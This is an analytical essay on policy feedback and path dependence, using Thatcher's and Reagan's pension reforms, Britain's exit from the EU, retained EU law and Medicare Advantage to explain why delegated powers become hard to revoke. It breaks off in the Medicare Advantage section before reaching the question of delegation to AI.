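# Policy feedback and reliance interests: why delegated powers become hard to take back, and whether delegation to AI is different

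## How a delegation becomes costly to reverse

Policy feedback is the effect a policy has on later politics through the interests, resources and beliefs it creates. Political scientists took up the term in the late 1980s and have used it mostly to explain why large public programmes, such as pensions and health insurance, outlast governments that dislike them. The idea also applies to delegation, which means handing a task or decision to another body or system while keeping the formal right to take it back. Legislatures delegate to agencies, and governments delegate to private companies and international bodies and have recently begun delegating to automated systems and AI models.

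Revocation means using the right to take a task back. It can involve replacing the agent, giving up the method, or returning the task to the people who did it before. This is often legally simple, since a legislature that created an agency by statute can abolish it by statute, and a ministry can let a contract lapse. Yet a legislature can hold the full legal right to revoke and still find revocation too difficult to attempt. Even if the statute has not changed, a reversal that would have been easy in the first year can be very hard in the tenth.

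The difference lies in what other people have done in the meantime. Some of them form a constituency, meaning the people and organisations that benefit from an arrangement and can act to defend it. Their opposition makes revocation politically dangerous. Some have a reliance interest, which is what a person stands to lose because they planned or invested on the assumption that the arrangement would continue. Revocation harms them even if nobody lobbies against it. People often belong to both groups, but not always. A contractor with many other customers may lobby hard for a contract and lose little when it ends. A retired person who never saved, because a public pension seemed certain, could lose a great deal and may belong to no organisation.

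### How policies change later politics

The most widely cited account of this process is *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), by the political scientist Paul Pierson. The paper reviews a scattered literature and sorts its claims under two mechanisms: policies give people resources and incentives, and they shape how people understand politics.

Resources and incentives are the easier mechanism to trace. A programme that pays benefits gives its recipients a reason to organise, as Union veterans did in the United States after Congress made Civil War pensions more generous. A programme can also leave a gap that an organiser fills. American health benefits for the elderly were inadequate, so the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) sold insurance to its members, and many people who joined for the insurance became part of a lobby with no equal in other countries. In Sweden, the state gave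 trade unions authority over unemployment funds, so workers had a strong private reason to join a union. Union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level in the countries that chose this design.

Pierson's review describes two effects that bear on delegation. When a policy depends on information or skilled staff that an outside group controls, the group gains influence over the policy. A government's abilities also depend on what it has and has not done before. Earlier American energy policy had left federal officials with little expertise in exploration and development, so they had little to build on for a larger public role when the energy crisis of the 1970s arrived. A government that delegates a task and lets its own staff disperse is in a similar position, because it no longer has the people to perform the task it has the right to take back.

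Ordinary people also respond to policies, often without any political purpose. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policy encouraged families and firms to invest in suburbs. The resulting houses, roads and commuting patterns constrained later governments on issues from energy to school desegregation, even without lobbying.

The mechanism of interpretation works through cues, which people rely on because they have little time or information. Pierson borrows two conditions from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Voters react to a policy when they notice an effect (visibility) and can link it to a government decision and to somebody responsible for it (traceability). A manufacturer sees at once that a tariff raises profits, but a shopper who dislikes high prices seldom thinks of trade policy. Both conditions tend to make revocation harder, because the people it hurts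 can trace their loss to one recent decision, while those harmed by the old arrangement may never have connected the harm with it.

Officials also learn from existing policies, and tend to see a familiar technique as the natural answer to the next problem. But a policy can also turn people against similar ones. Middle-class reformers came to regard Civil War pensions as a patronage scandal, which hindered later proposals for federal social spending. Researchers now use the term self-undermining feedback for the general pattern of a policy weakening its own support over time.

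As Pierson complained, the evidence for these effects in 1993 consisted mainly of persuasive single cases. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, reviewed the next two decades of research on the general public and found stronger evidence for effects on behaviour than on attitudes. Older Americans went from being the least politically active age group to the most active. Campbell attributes this to Social Security, the federal pension programme, which gave them money and free time, tied their welfare visibly to the government, and gave interest groups an identifiable public to mobilise. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who depend on the programme for more of their income. Attitudes changed much less. The public supported the work requirements and time limits that Congress added to cash welfare in 1996, but attitudes to the programme and its recipients stayed the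 same.

Benefits do not always produce defenders, either. Recipients of cash welfare participated in politics even less than their limited resources would predict, and Campbell points to the low payments and to caseworkers whose control over benefits could seem arbitrary. Delegation seems likely to be similarly uneven. An arrangement that gives a group a large, steady and visible benefit will probably acquire defenders, but one that its users find humiliating may not.

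### Increasing returns

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) turned from the effects of particular policies to the general process behind them. Pierson uses "path dependence" only for processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step on it more attractive than the alternatives, so leaving the path becomes harder over time. Many scholars use the term for any case in which earlier events affect later ones, which excludes very little. Pierson's definition excludes, for example, an arrangement that was hard to leave on the first day and is no harder to leave ten years later.

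The standard illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at one half, rises to two thirds if the first ball is red, and reaches three quarters if the second is red too. The proportion of red balls eventually settles down, but nobody can predict where. With this starting mix, every final proportion is equally likely.

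Early draws matter far more than late ones. The first draw moves the share of the winning colour from 50 to 67 per cent, whereas a draw from an urn of a thousand balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reversal also gets harder as the urn fills. One extra black ball restores an even split when the urn holds two red balls and one black, but it takes a thousand when the urn holds 2,000 red and 1,000 black, even though the proportions are the same. The urn is a crude model of politics because it leaves out people's choices, and Pierson suspects that real processes more often have two possible end states than an unlimited number.

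Pierson takes four causes of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies. The first is high set-up costs. Once a company has built a payment system for a government department, it can process each further payment cheaply, while a rival would have to build its own system before processing any. The second is learning, which adds to the company's advantage because staff and users get better at working with the system they have and find ways to improve it.

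Coordination effects arise when an option becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers preferred another. A railway company that later wanted to change gauge had to pay for the conversion and persuade neighbouring companies to convert too. Arthur's remaining condition is adaptive expectations. People who expect an option to prevail choose it to avoid being left with the losing one, which helps make the expectation come true. A supplier that believes a government contract will last designs its products around it, which gives the government another reason to renew.

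The economic historian Douglass North extended these conditions from technologies to institutions, and Pierson extended them to politics in general. Pierson gives four reasons why politics should be especially prone to increasing returns.

Much political action is collective. A party or lobby achieves little until enough people join, and each person's decision depends on a guess about what others will do, so an existing group has a large advantage over a new one. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when Skocpol wrote. This persistence is impressive, but the other 30 had fallen below the mark by then, though some of them remained large.

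Many political institutions also bind people whether they approve or not. Unlike an employee with a bad boss, who can look for another job, a citizen who dislikes a law usually has to live with it, and so acquires skills and makes investments that suit it. Political authority is a further source of increasing returns, because those who hold it can rewrite the rules to gain more of it. Arthur's work on technology does not cover this source. Finally, it is hard to tell how well political arrangements work. Politics has no equivalent of price, many goals compete, and long chains of cause and effect separate a decision from its results. People interpret what they see through their existing beliefs, so a mistaken belief about how well an arrangement works can last a long time.

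Pierson argues that three things make mistakes harder to correct in politics than in markets. The first is that competition and learning are weak. An inefficient firm may lose its customers to a better one, but a poorly performing agency rarely faces a rival that can take over its work. Public performance is also hard to judge, which slows learning even where officials want to improve.

Politicians' short time horizons are the next obstacle, because the burdens of a switch usually come early and the benefits late, when somebody else may hold office. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman did not want to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010.

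Political institutions also favour the status quo, partly by design. Politicians who expect to lose power design agencies that their opponents will find hard to control, even if this means giving up control themselves. They may also limit their own power because the commitment is useful. A monarch who gives parliament control over taxes can no longer seize merchants' wealth at will, and merchants who believe this will invest more. Some delegations work in the same way, since an independent central bank would be of little use if ministers could overrule it whenever they disliked an interest rate. Pierson cites the European Union's unanimity requirements as an example of a high barrier to reform. He had made a similar argument in 1996 about how European governments lose control over the bodies they create.

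### Sunk costs and switching costs

People often use sunk costs to explain why old arrangements persist. Pierson did so in 1993, but by 2000 considered the term unfortunate. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no one can recover. If a ministry has spent 50 million on a computer system, the money is gone whether the ministry keeps the system or scraps it, so a rational choice between the two should ignore it. The choice should count all switching costs, which are what the ministry must still spend or give up to change to an alternative, such as new equipment, retraining, new contracts and perhaps a year of worse service.

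Sunk costs and switching costs are easy to confuse because the same past investment can produce both. Money spent on training staff is sunk, but the skill it bought is still useful every day. Switching would discard that skill and require new training. Past investment matters to a present decision only through effects like these.

A good alternative can stop being worth adopting as the cost of switching to it grows. Suppose an alternative to the present arrangement would save 10 million a year for ten years from the date of the switch, or 100 million in all. Switching costs 20 million at the start, and 20 million more for each year the present arrangement stays in use, as more people adapt to it.

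| Years of use before the switch | Total saving (millions) | Switching cost (millions) | Net gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 140 | −40 |

After *t* years the switching cost is 20 + 20*t*, so the switch pays only during the first four years, while that cost is less than 100. In the sixth year, staying with the present arrangement is the right decision on these figures, even though it has not improved and the alternative would still save 10 million annually. If there was a mistake, it was not switching earlier, while the switch was cheap. The calculation does not include the amount originally spent on the present arrangement.

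Savings in the future are worth less than savings now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the ten years of savings are worth only about 77 million on the day of the switch, so the break-even point comes forward to just under three years. Switching costs also seldom rise in a straight line. They may jump when the last employees who knew the old method retire, and fall when equipment wears out and needs replacing anyway. The break-even point also depends on whose time horizon counts. A politician who faces an election in two years and ignores everything after it counts only 20 million in savings. For that politician, switching on the first day breaks even, and any later switch loses money.

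The table's largest omission is who pays, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose a government considers the switch after two years, when the net gain is still 40 million, and the switching cost of 60 million falls on thirty companies while the savings go to five million taxpayers. Each taxpayer would gain 2 a year, while each company would lose 2 million. The companies know what they would lose and are few enough to organize easily, whereas most of the taxpayers will never hear of the proposal. Revocation may therefore fail politically well before its costs exceed its savings, and how long before depends on how concentrated the losses are.

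The government could close the gap by compensating the companies, since the total gain is large enough to cover their losses. But it would have to pay the compensation now, while the savings would come later and be spread widely, which brings back the problem of time horizons.

### Thatcher, Reagan and the double payment

Pierson (1992) took his founding case from pension reform, asking in *"Policy Feedbacks" and Political Change* why Margaret Thatcher had achieved more than Ronald Reagan, a fellow conservative. Each government ran its own public pension, so neither scheme was a delegation in the strict sense. The comparison is still relevant to delegation because people came to depend on an arrangement that the legislature was always free to change.

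The two leaders inherited pension schemes of very different ages. American Social Security had paid pensions out of current contributions since 1939. Britain had a basic state pension, but its State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) dated only from 1978. Labour and Conservative governments had alternated through the 1960s and 1970s, so no earlier plan had time to mature. Harold Wilson's Labour government had one such plan before Parliament when it lost the election of June 1970. By 1980 public pensions replaced on average 66 per cent of a retired couple's previous earnings in the United States and 47 per cent in Britain.

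Thatcher's government cut SERPS heavily. The pension would fall from 25 to 20 per cent of qualifying earnings, and would be based on average earnings over a whole working life instead of the best twenty years. Widows and widowers would inherit half of a spouse's pension instead of all of it. Even for someone whose earnings never varied, these changes cut the pension by a fifth and the survivor's share from 25 per cent of qualifying earnings to 10. The government also encouraged people to move into private pensions. Congress trimmed Social Security in 1983, partly by taxing some of the benefits, but Reagan could not restructure it, and Pierson judged that the system's maturity made any major privatisation unthinkable.

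The main obstacle was the double-payment problem. Under a pay-as-you-go scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to do the same for them. Suppose each worker pays 10 per cent of wages into this scheme, and under a private scheme would save that 10 per cent for their own old age instead. Current pensioners have already retired, relying on the public promise, and cannot go back and save. Unless the government abandons them, workers during the transition must pay 10 per cent for their parents and another 10 per cent for themselves. Campbell describes the same difficulty, noting that payroll taxes already go to current benefits, so there is no spare money to put in individual accounts.

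A young scheme has made fewer promises, so the second payment is smaller. Britain still faced one, and the government absorbed much of the double payment to limit the political outcry. Pierson reports an estimate by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that by 1993 the extra tax costs of the reform would exceed the savings on SERPS by £5.9 billion. The estimate supports the mechanism because the predicted cost appeared even in the country where reversal succeeded.

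The comparison is less conclusive about how much the age of the schemes explains. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can pass a law that an American president has to negotiate through Congress. American pensioners also had the AARP, while the British pensioner lobby was weak. The AARP's strength also came partly from policy feedback, but from gaps in health insurance rather than the double payment. Two countries are too few to separate these influences. Still, even a president with a compliant Congress would have faced the double-payment problem, because it is a matter of arithmetic.

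Pierson adds that this kind of lock-in is hard to observe because, once the alternative has become implausible, politicians usually stop proposing it and there is no conflict to study. Attempted reversals are therefore a biased sample, which probably overrepresents arrangements that looked easy enough to reverse.

### The objection from economics

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that lock-in matters much less than its theorists suppose. In their view, it makes little sense to call an outcome inefficient if people chose as well as the available information allowed and only hindsight shows a better path. The cases that matter are those where a better option was feasible and people could have known it. They argued that such cases are rare in markets, because anyone who sees the better option can profit from it. Investors will fund a superior product through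 its early losses, and patents and property rights allow them to collect the later gains.

Pierson grants that the argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between products, but replies that it has little force elsewhere, least of all in politics. Nobody can patent a better pension system or sell shares in a better regulator, so whoever bears the cost of introducing one cannot collect the gains. The markets that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on also require institutions, such as property law, that markets did not supply. And an error that nobody could have foreseen still helps explain why a country has its current arrangements, even if it offers no lesson to policymakers.

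This reply seems right, but it shows only that politics lacks a particular remedy, not that bad arrangements commonly get stuck there. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) maintained that claims of inferior lock-in had no empirical support in private markets, but conceded that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Pierson admits that path-dependent explanations are hard to test because they involve many variables, long sequences of events and few cases.

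Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether the surviving option is worse than the one people gave up. That part of the dispute does not matter for revocation, because a delegation can become costly to reverse even if it was, and still is, the best choice available. How hard it is to revoke depends on whether the cost of leaving rises over time and whether those who would bear that cost can prevent the change.

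Governments, unlike markets, can compel people to abandon an entrenched arrangement. When the main difficulty is that everybody must switch at once, a law can set the date. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of metric units, which he considers a modest case because the switching costs were low and the problem was mostly one of coordination. Where switching costs are high, he doubts that governments will often be willing or able to impose the change. He does not claim that even these arrangements are permanent. They continue to change within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the process that kept them in place.

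## The European Union and Britain's exit

A country that joins the European Union hands decisions on trade, farming, product standards and much else to bodies it shares with the other members. It keeps the right to leave, so membership is an unusually large delegation. In *The Path to European Integration*, Pierson (1994) thought that after several decades governments had less control over this arrangement than most specialists in international relations supposed, and that leaving had become "virtually unthinkable". He published the finished article in 1996, and Britain voted to leave twenty years later.

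### How governments lose control

Over time, Pierson saw gaps open between what governments wanted and what the EU did. He therefore argued against the view that the EU is essentially a forum where sovereign states bargain. He accepted that this view looks right at any single moment, because governments negotiate the treaties and vote on the laws.

Some of the gaps come from the bodies that governments created. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws, so it can choose which ideas to put forward, in what order and combination. It also assembles the committees of experts who work out technical rules. The European Court of Justice must rule on the cases that reach it. It decides by simple majority and publishes neither votes nor dissents, which shelters its judges from pressure at home.

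In the Single European Act, a 1986 treaty, governments agreed to decide workplace health and safety rules by qualified majority, because they worried that national rules could be trade barriers in disguise. The common standards were often higher than those of any member state. They also covered production processes, which a single market in goods did not obviously require. The poorer southern members had the most to lose, but they had few specialists to send to the committees, and those they sent either joined the consensus or could not keep up with the work.

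Pierson's other sources of lost control are politicians' short time horizons, unforeseen consequences and changes of government, and all three appear in the history of equal pay. The founding treaty of 1957 required equal pay for men and women, but governments regarded that article as a face-saving concession to France, and nobody made much use of it for almost two decades. In the 1970s governments wanted an easy way to respond to the women's movement, so they passed directives that gave the article some content. Officials who negotiated the directives later admitted in interviews that they had not known how much force the provisions would have. The more conservative governments that came to office after 1980 had little interest in passing more directives, but by then the Court had enough legal material to require extensive changes to national social security law and company employment practices.

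### Why they cannot easily take it back

A US congressional committee needs a simple majority to discipline an agency. EU governments need unanimity to amend a treaty and a Commission proposal to pass ordinary legislation, and the Commission is unlikely to propose weakening itself. The rules that make a new EU policy hard to adopt therefore also make it hard to reverse.

Governments did manage one such reversal. In the *Barber* case, the Court applied equal treatment to retirement ages in occupational pensions. Applying the ruling retroactively could have cost up to £40 billion in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany, by the estimates Pierson cites. After intense lobbying, the member states unanimously added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited retroactive claims but left the ruling in force for the future. Pierson expected such corrections to be rare, and few disputes seem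 likely to alarm every government at once.

The political scientist Lisa Martin warned against inferring too much from the independence of EU bodies. An agent that expects governments to correct it if it oversteps will avoid overstepping, so governments may seem inactive because their control is effective. Pierson replies that the threat of correction depends on governments' ability to carry it out, which the unanimity rule makes doubtful.

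A government could still escape the unanimity rule by leaving the EU, but Pierson argued that increasing returns make this harder over time. Companies, workers and officials make long-term commitments on the assumption that EU rules will continue, and each year of commitments makes departure more disruptive. He called these commitments sunk costs, but he mostly meant switching costs. New governments also inherit the *acquis communautaire*, the body of existing EU law, which keeps growing. They can sometimes negotiate an exemption from a new treaty obligation, as Britain and Denmark did over the single currency, but they cannot discard the inherited commitments they dislike.

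### The case that governments stayed in charge

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik is the best-known defender of the view Pierson attacked. In *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (2018), he restated a theory he first set out in 1993. In this theory, governments decide what they want on each issue, mainly in response to domestic groups with a stake in it. They then bargain, and those with the least to gain from a deal win the most concessions. Finally, they set up common institutions to make sure everyone keeps to the deal.

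Much of Moravcsik's evidence concerns how the institutions have changed. Heads of government now set the EU's agenda through the European Council. National officials supervise the Commission through committees, and ministers usually seek consensus even when the treaties would let them outvote a reluctant member. He argues that the institutions look almost nothing like those of 1957 and that member states mostly welcome the difference. This counts against the view that governments are stuck with what their predecessors built.

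Moravcsik also replies directly to Pierson. He argues that adaptation is often the purpose of an agreement, since a government that opens its markets wants companies to invest in exporting and then defend open markets. Some unwelcome consequences are inevitable in any large undertaking. The interesting case is a policy that nearly every member regrets and none can leave, and he finds only one strong example, the euro. He doubts that many countries would join it if they could choose again, yet none has left.

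Moravcsik adds that Pierson wrongly predicted an uncontrollable wave of European social policy. This seems unfair, at least to the 1994 draft, in which Pierson describes a record of high aspirations and modest results and warns that pressure for integration need not lead in any particular direction. Moravcsik's point about the euro is more useful because he accepts there that lock-in happens, so the dispute is about how often.

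Moravcsik and Pierson both thought leaving the EU would be extremely difficult, but for different reasons. Moravcsik thought so because membership is so useful. For Pierson, leaving is also difficult because people have arranged their affairs around membership, and this difficulty grows with time. An expensive exit would therefore fit either theory. To tell the theories apart, one has to look at what the money was spent on and what the departing country chose to keep.

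### From accession to departure

Britain joined the European Communities on 1 January 1973, and voters confirmed the decision in a referendum in 1975. At the time, the treaties contained no procedure for leaving. The Lisbon Treaty added one, Article 50, which came into force in December 2009. It allows a member to decide on its own to leave. Membership ends two years after the member gives notice, even without an agreement, unless every member agrees to extend the period. A government that could not get unanimous support for reform could now leave without the other members' consent.

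Before deciding to leave, Britain tried to change its terms of membership. The prime minister, David Cameron, renegotiated them in February 2016, and one of his main aims was to limit in-work benefits for people arriving from other member states. Pierson had described in 1994 how thirty years of regulations and court rulings had gradually removed governments' power to reserve social benefits for their own citizens, mostly without public attention. Cameron needed the agreement of all 27 other members, and he secured a temporary restriction on newcomers' benefits that would itself have required EU approval.

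On 23 June 2016, 52 per cent of voters chose to leave, and Cameron's deal lapsed. His successor, Theresa May, gave formal notice on 29 March 2017. After three extensions, Britain left on 31 January 2020. EU rules still applied until a transition period ended on 31 December 2020, so businesses followed largely the same rules for four and a half years after the vote.

### What leaving cost

The narrowest measure of the switching cost is what the government spent on the change itself. The National Audit Office found that departments had spent at least £4.4 billion on preparations by the day Britain left, and that more than 22,000 officials were working on them at the peak. Britain would not have needed the new customs systems and emergency plans if it had stayed.

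The financial settlement with the EU was larger and attracted more attention. In December 2017 the Treasury expected it to be between £35 billion and £39 billion. Most of it covered obligations that Britain had taken on as a member, including budget contributions up to the end of 2020 and a share of EU pensions. Britain would have paid much of this anyway, so the settlement is a poor measure of the cost of leaving.

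The effect on the economy is far bigger than either, and economists disagree about its size. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, has assumed since 2020 that leaving will make Britain 4 per cent less productive in the long run than it would have been as a member. In 2023 the independent National Institute of Economic and Social Research put the loss of national income at 2 to 3 per cent so far, rising to 5 or 6 per cent by 2035. In late 2025 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the loss had already reached 6 to 8 per cent. Britain's economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so a 2 per cent loss is about £60 billion a year.

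Many of these estimates compare Britain with a mixture of similar countries, because nobody can observe how it would have done had it stayed in the EU. The result depends on which countries are included, and the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022 affected them differently. Graham Gudgin, an economist who supported leaving, has long argued that such estimates greatly exaggerate the loss. Given this disagreement, no single figure deserves much confidence, though most independent estimates put the loss at several per cent.

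These losses are also of two kinds. The official forecast is based mainly on new trade barriers, which reduce the benefits Britain had as a member. Moravcsik's theory emphasises this kind of loss. Bloom and colleagues also blame years of uncertainty and the management time companies spent preparing, which are costs of changing course and closer to what Pierson had in mind. Nobody has convincingly separated the two, and it may not be possible, because a supply chain that crosses the Channel is both a benefit of membership and an adaptation to it.

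### The people who had moved

Several million citizens of other EU countries had settled in Britain on the understanding that they could stay, and more than a million British citizens had done the same elsewhere in the EU. Few people had a stronger reliance interest, but many of them could not vote in the referendum, including most EU citizens in Britain (Irish, Maltese and Cypriot citizens could). They had almost no weight as a constituency when the decision was made, although the EU's negotiators later made their rights one of the first subjects of the talks.

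The withdrawal agreement protected people who had moved before the end of 2020. Those in Britain had to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme. People with five years' residence could obtain settled status, a permanent right to live and work in the country. More recent arrivals could obtain pre-settled status, which was temporary, and qualify for settled status later. The Home Office had expected between 3.5 and 4.1 million applicants, but more than five million people obtained one status or the other.

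The scheme protected people who had already relied on free movement, but not those who came later. A Polish nurse who arrived in December 2020 could stay, while a colleague who arrived a month later needed a visa. This made revocation easier, because the people with the most to lose from it were no longer an obstacle. But people had to apply, in most cases by June 2021, and some who had lived in Britain for decades did not realise they needed to.

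The Home Office's estimate was too low because free movement had required no registration. The government did not know how many people had come to depend on free movement until it tried to end it.

### The law that stayed

EU regulations had applied directly in Britain without being written into British law, so they would have stopped applying when Britain left. Parliament therefore passed the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which copied EU law as it stood at the end of the transition into domestic law. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report June 2025* (2026), the aim was continuity and certainty. Later governments and parliaments could then decide what to change. Lawyers called the copied law retained EU law, and since January 2024 its official name has been assimilated law.

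In 2022 the Conservative government tried to reverse the default with a bill that would have repealed all of this law at the end of 2023, except the pieces ministers chose to keep or reform. But nobody had a complete record of this law. The UK Government's *Retained EU law and assimilated law dashboard* (2022), a public list, began in June 2022 with 2,417 pieces. Departments kept finding more, and the final count in July 2026 was 6,921. Under the original plan, any law that officials had failed to find would have expired without anyone deciding that it should.

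According to the Open University's *The boundless mystery of Assimilated EU Law* (2026), legal scholars, businesses and some of the government's own MPs objected to automatic expiry, and ministers dropped it. The Act that Parliament passed in June 2023 instead kept any law it did not name for repeal. It named 587, according to Local Government Lawyer.

The position two and a half years later was as follows.

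| Status on 23 December 2025 | Instruments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4,350 | 63% |
| Repealed | 1,597 | 23% |
| Amended | 848 | 12% |
| Expired | 76 | 1% |
| Replaced | 51 | under 1% |
| To be confirmed | 3 | under 1% |
| Total | 6,925 | 100% |

Five years after the transition ended, Britain had repealed or replaced slightly less than a quarter of the EU law it had kept. This figure counts a minor decision about one product the same as a major regulation on chemicals, and it treats as unchanged 365 financial instruments that Parliament has already marked for repeal. Since January 2024 British courts have generally stopped applying EU principles when they interpret this law, so the same wording may gradually take on a different meaning. The current government has slowed that process. Green Alliance's *The fate of retained EU laws since Brexit* (2025) notes that the government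 decided not to bring into force a section of the 2023 Act that would have encouraged courts to depart from EU case law more often.

Some of the amendments kept EU arrangements going. In 2025 ministers changed the rules on noise from outdoor equipment so that manufacturers can keep selling in Great Britain with the EU's CE mark instead of the British mark designed to replace it. Another amendment lets suppliers use EU approvals for parts of vehicles' emergency systems, so they do not have to test them twice. Britain had the power to insist on its own mark and tests, but manufacturers who sell across Europe would then have had to pay to meet both British and EU requirements. The same coordination effect led new railways to use their neighbours' gauge.

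Repeal has also slowed. The UK Government reported that it had revoked or reformed 2,361 instruments by June 2024 and 2,572 by December 2025, an increase of 211 in eighteen months. At that rate it would take about thirty years to change the rest, although nobody proposes to change them all. The previous government promised in its *Retained EU Law Parliamentary Report June 2023* to revoke or reform more than half of all the instruments by June 2026. Six months before that deadline, the share was 37 per cent. Meeting the target required almost 900 more instruments to be revoked or reformed, compared with 61 in the previous six months.

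Most of the special powers in the 2023 Act expired on 23 June 2026, ten years after the referendum. They had let ministers alter this law by secondary legislation, which takes little parliamentary time. Many changes will now need a new Act of Parliament, as the Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers* points out. The government says it will continue reform under other laws, and in the second half of 2025 it was already making nearly all its changes that way. But repealing the rest of this law is legally harder than it was in 2023, and the government no longer counts how much of it remains.

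Britain may have left some instruments unchanged by choice, not because it is stuck with them. British ministers had helped to write much of this law and may have approved of it, and the Labour government elected in 2024 wants closer relations with the EU. The stronger evidence of lock-in comes from 2022 and 2023, when the government wanted wholesale repeal and had a large majority in the House of Commons, but retreated because it could not tell what would happen to the people and businesses that depended on the law.

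### How the two theories fared

Neither Pierson nor Moravcsik foresaw the outcome. Pierson had claimed that exit was virtually unthinkable, and Moravcsik dismissed Brexit as "kabuki drama" (Schimmelfennig 2022). In 2018 Moravcsik thought that Britain might still not leave. If it did, he expected the government to leave in name but keep policy as close as possible to what it had been, and he thought Britain would probably remain, in effect, in the EU's market for goods and its customs arrangements. Great Britain instead left both and ended free movement. His forecast was more accurate for Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU rules on goods so that the border with Ireland can stay open, and more accurate still for domestic legislation, where most of the text has not changed.

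Pierson wrongly inferred from the high economic cost of leaving the EU that no member state would leave. That cost deters only people who expect it and care about it more than about what they would gain. Many who voted to leave doubted the economic forecasts, and others thought self-government was worth some loss of income. Voters in a referendum also differ from the actors in Pierson's theory, who are mostly governments concerned about the next election and organised groups with investments to protect. Companies that depended on the single market had lobbied effectively in Brussels for decades, but they could not vote in the referendum of 23 June 2016.

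His claim that leaving becomes harder over time holds up better, but it can't be tested if both staying and a difficult departure count as proof of lock-in. A fair test would compare an early exit with a late one. Britain would have provided the early case if it had left in 1975, after two years of membership, but voters chose to stay. Greenland, which joined with Denmark in 1973, did leave in 1985, after negotiations that were largely about fishing. It had around 50,000 people and little other trade to protect, which may explain its easy departure better than its twelve years of membership do.

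The best evidence that time mattered is how much the government had to sort out. If Britain had left in 1975, after two years of membership, its government would have faced much less European law and few people who had moved in reliance on membership. The government that left in 2020 faced almost 7,000 legal instruments and more than five million residents, and it had underestimated both numbers.

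## Medicare Advantage, public insurance run by private companies

Medicare Advantage provides American public health insurance through private companies to about 35 million people. Most of them are over 65 and so in the most politically active age group, whereas many of the people with the most to lose from Britain's exit could not vote on it. Congress could end the arrangement with an ordinary law, but it has never come close, and even its attempts to pay the companies less have often been delayed or scaled back.

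### How the government pays the insurers

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals a set price for each service. Traditional Medicare does not cover most dental, hearing and eye care, and it sets no annual limit on what a patient may have to pay. Many people therefore buy a private supplement, known as Medigap.

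Since the 1980s people have been able to choose a private plan instead. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each person, however much care that person uses, and pays more for people with a higher "risk score", which depends largely on their recorded illnesses. The insurer must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers, but it can restrict the choice of doctors and require advance approval for treatments. In 1985 the government set the payment at 95 per cent of what traditional Medicare spent, because it expected private plans to be more efficient and wanted a share of the savings. But private plans as a whole have never cost the government less than traditional Medicare, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

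The payment formula helps explain why. Each county has a benchmark, the most the government will pay for basic coverage, which ranges from 95 to 115 per cent of average spending in traditional Medicare there. Insurers with good quality ratings get a higher benchmark. Each insurer bids the amount it says it needs to provide that coverage. If the bid is below the benchmark, as almost all bids are, the government pays the bid plus a rebate, usually 65 or 70 per cent of the difference.

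Suppose traditional Medicare spends $1,000 a month on the average person in a county with a benchmark of $1,150, and an insurer bids $950 to provide the basic benefits. With a 65 per cent rebate, the insurer also receives $130 of the $200 difference between its bid and the benchmark, so the government pays $1,080. That is 8 per cent more than traditional Medicare spends, even though the insurer's bid was 5 per cent lower.

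Insurers must use the rebate for extra benefits or lower charges, though some of it covers their administration and profit. In 2026 it averages $2,660 a year per person, more than twice the 2018 figure. Insurers spent nearly $24 billion in 2023 on services that Medicare does not cover, according to MedPAC (2026). They spent the most on dental care, $6.6 billion, and the rest on things such as glasses, hearing aids, gym membership, meals and transport.

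### Companies and clients as joint defenders

Campbell, who reviewed the research on policy feedback, had already studied this programme with the political scientist Kimberly Morgan. They call it "delegated governance" when the government pays for a public benefit and private bodies provide it. In *Using the Private Sector to Deliver Public Benefits*, they explain that the attraction is mostly political. Americans want social benefits but distrust big government, so politicians expand the benefits and keep the government's role hard to see. Companies that might have blocked a programme will accept it if they help run it. Politicians can also let somebody else make awkward decisions, such as which treatments to cover.

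*The Delegated Welfare State* (2011) argued that this kind of delegation could create its own defenders, both companies that earn money from a programme and clients who value what those companies provide.

In Medicare Advantage, the process starts with the government paying insurers above cost. Insurers spend much of the extra money on benefits, which enrollees in MedPAC's focus groups name as their main reason for joining. As enrolment grows, the insurers come to depend on the programme. By one estimate, their gross profits on these plans are twice those on their other insurance. In 2023 Humana, one of the largest insurers, announced it would stop selling coverage to employers and concentrate on Medicare Advantage. This dependence gives insurers a strong reason to lobby for the payments, and their lobbying is more effective because millions of voters would notice a cut.

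Many more people share the cost of these benefits than receive them. MedPAC estimates that the higher payments add about $175 a year to every Medicare member's premiums, including people in traditional Medicare who get none of the extras, and taxpayers cover the rest.

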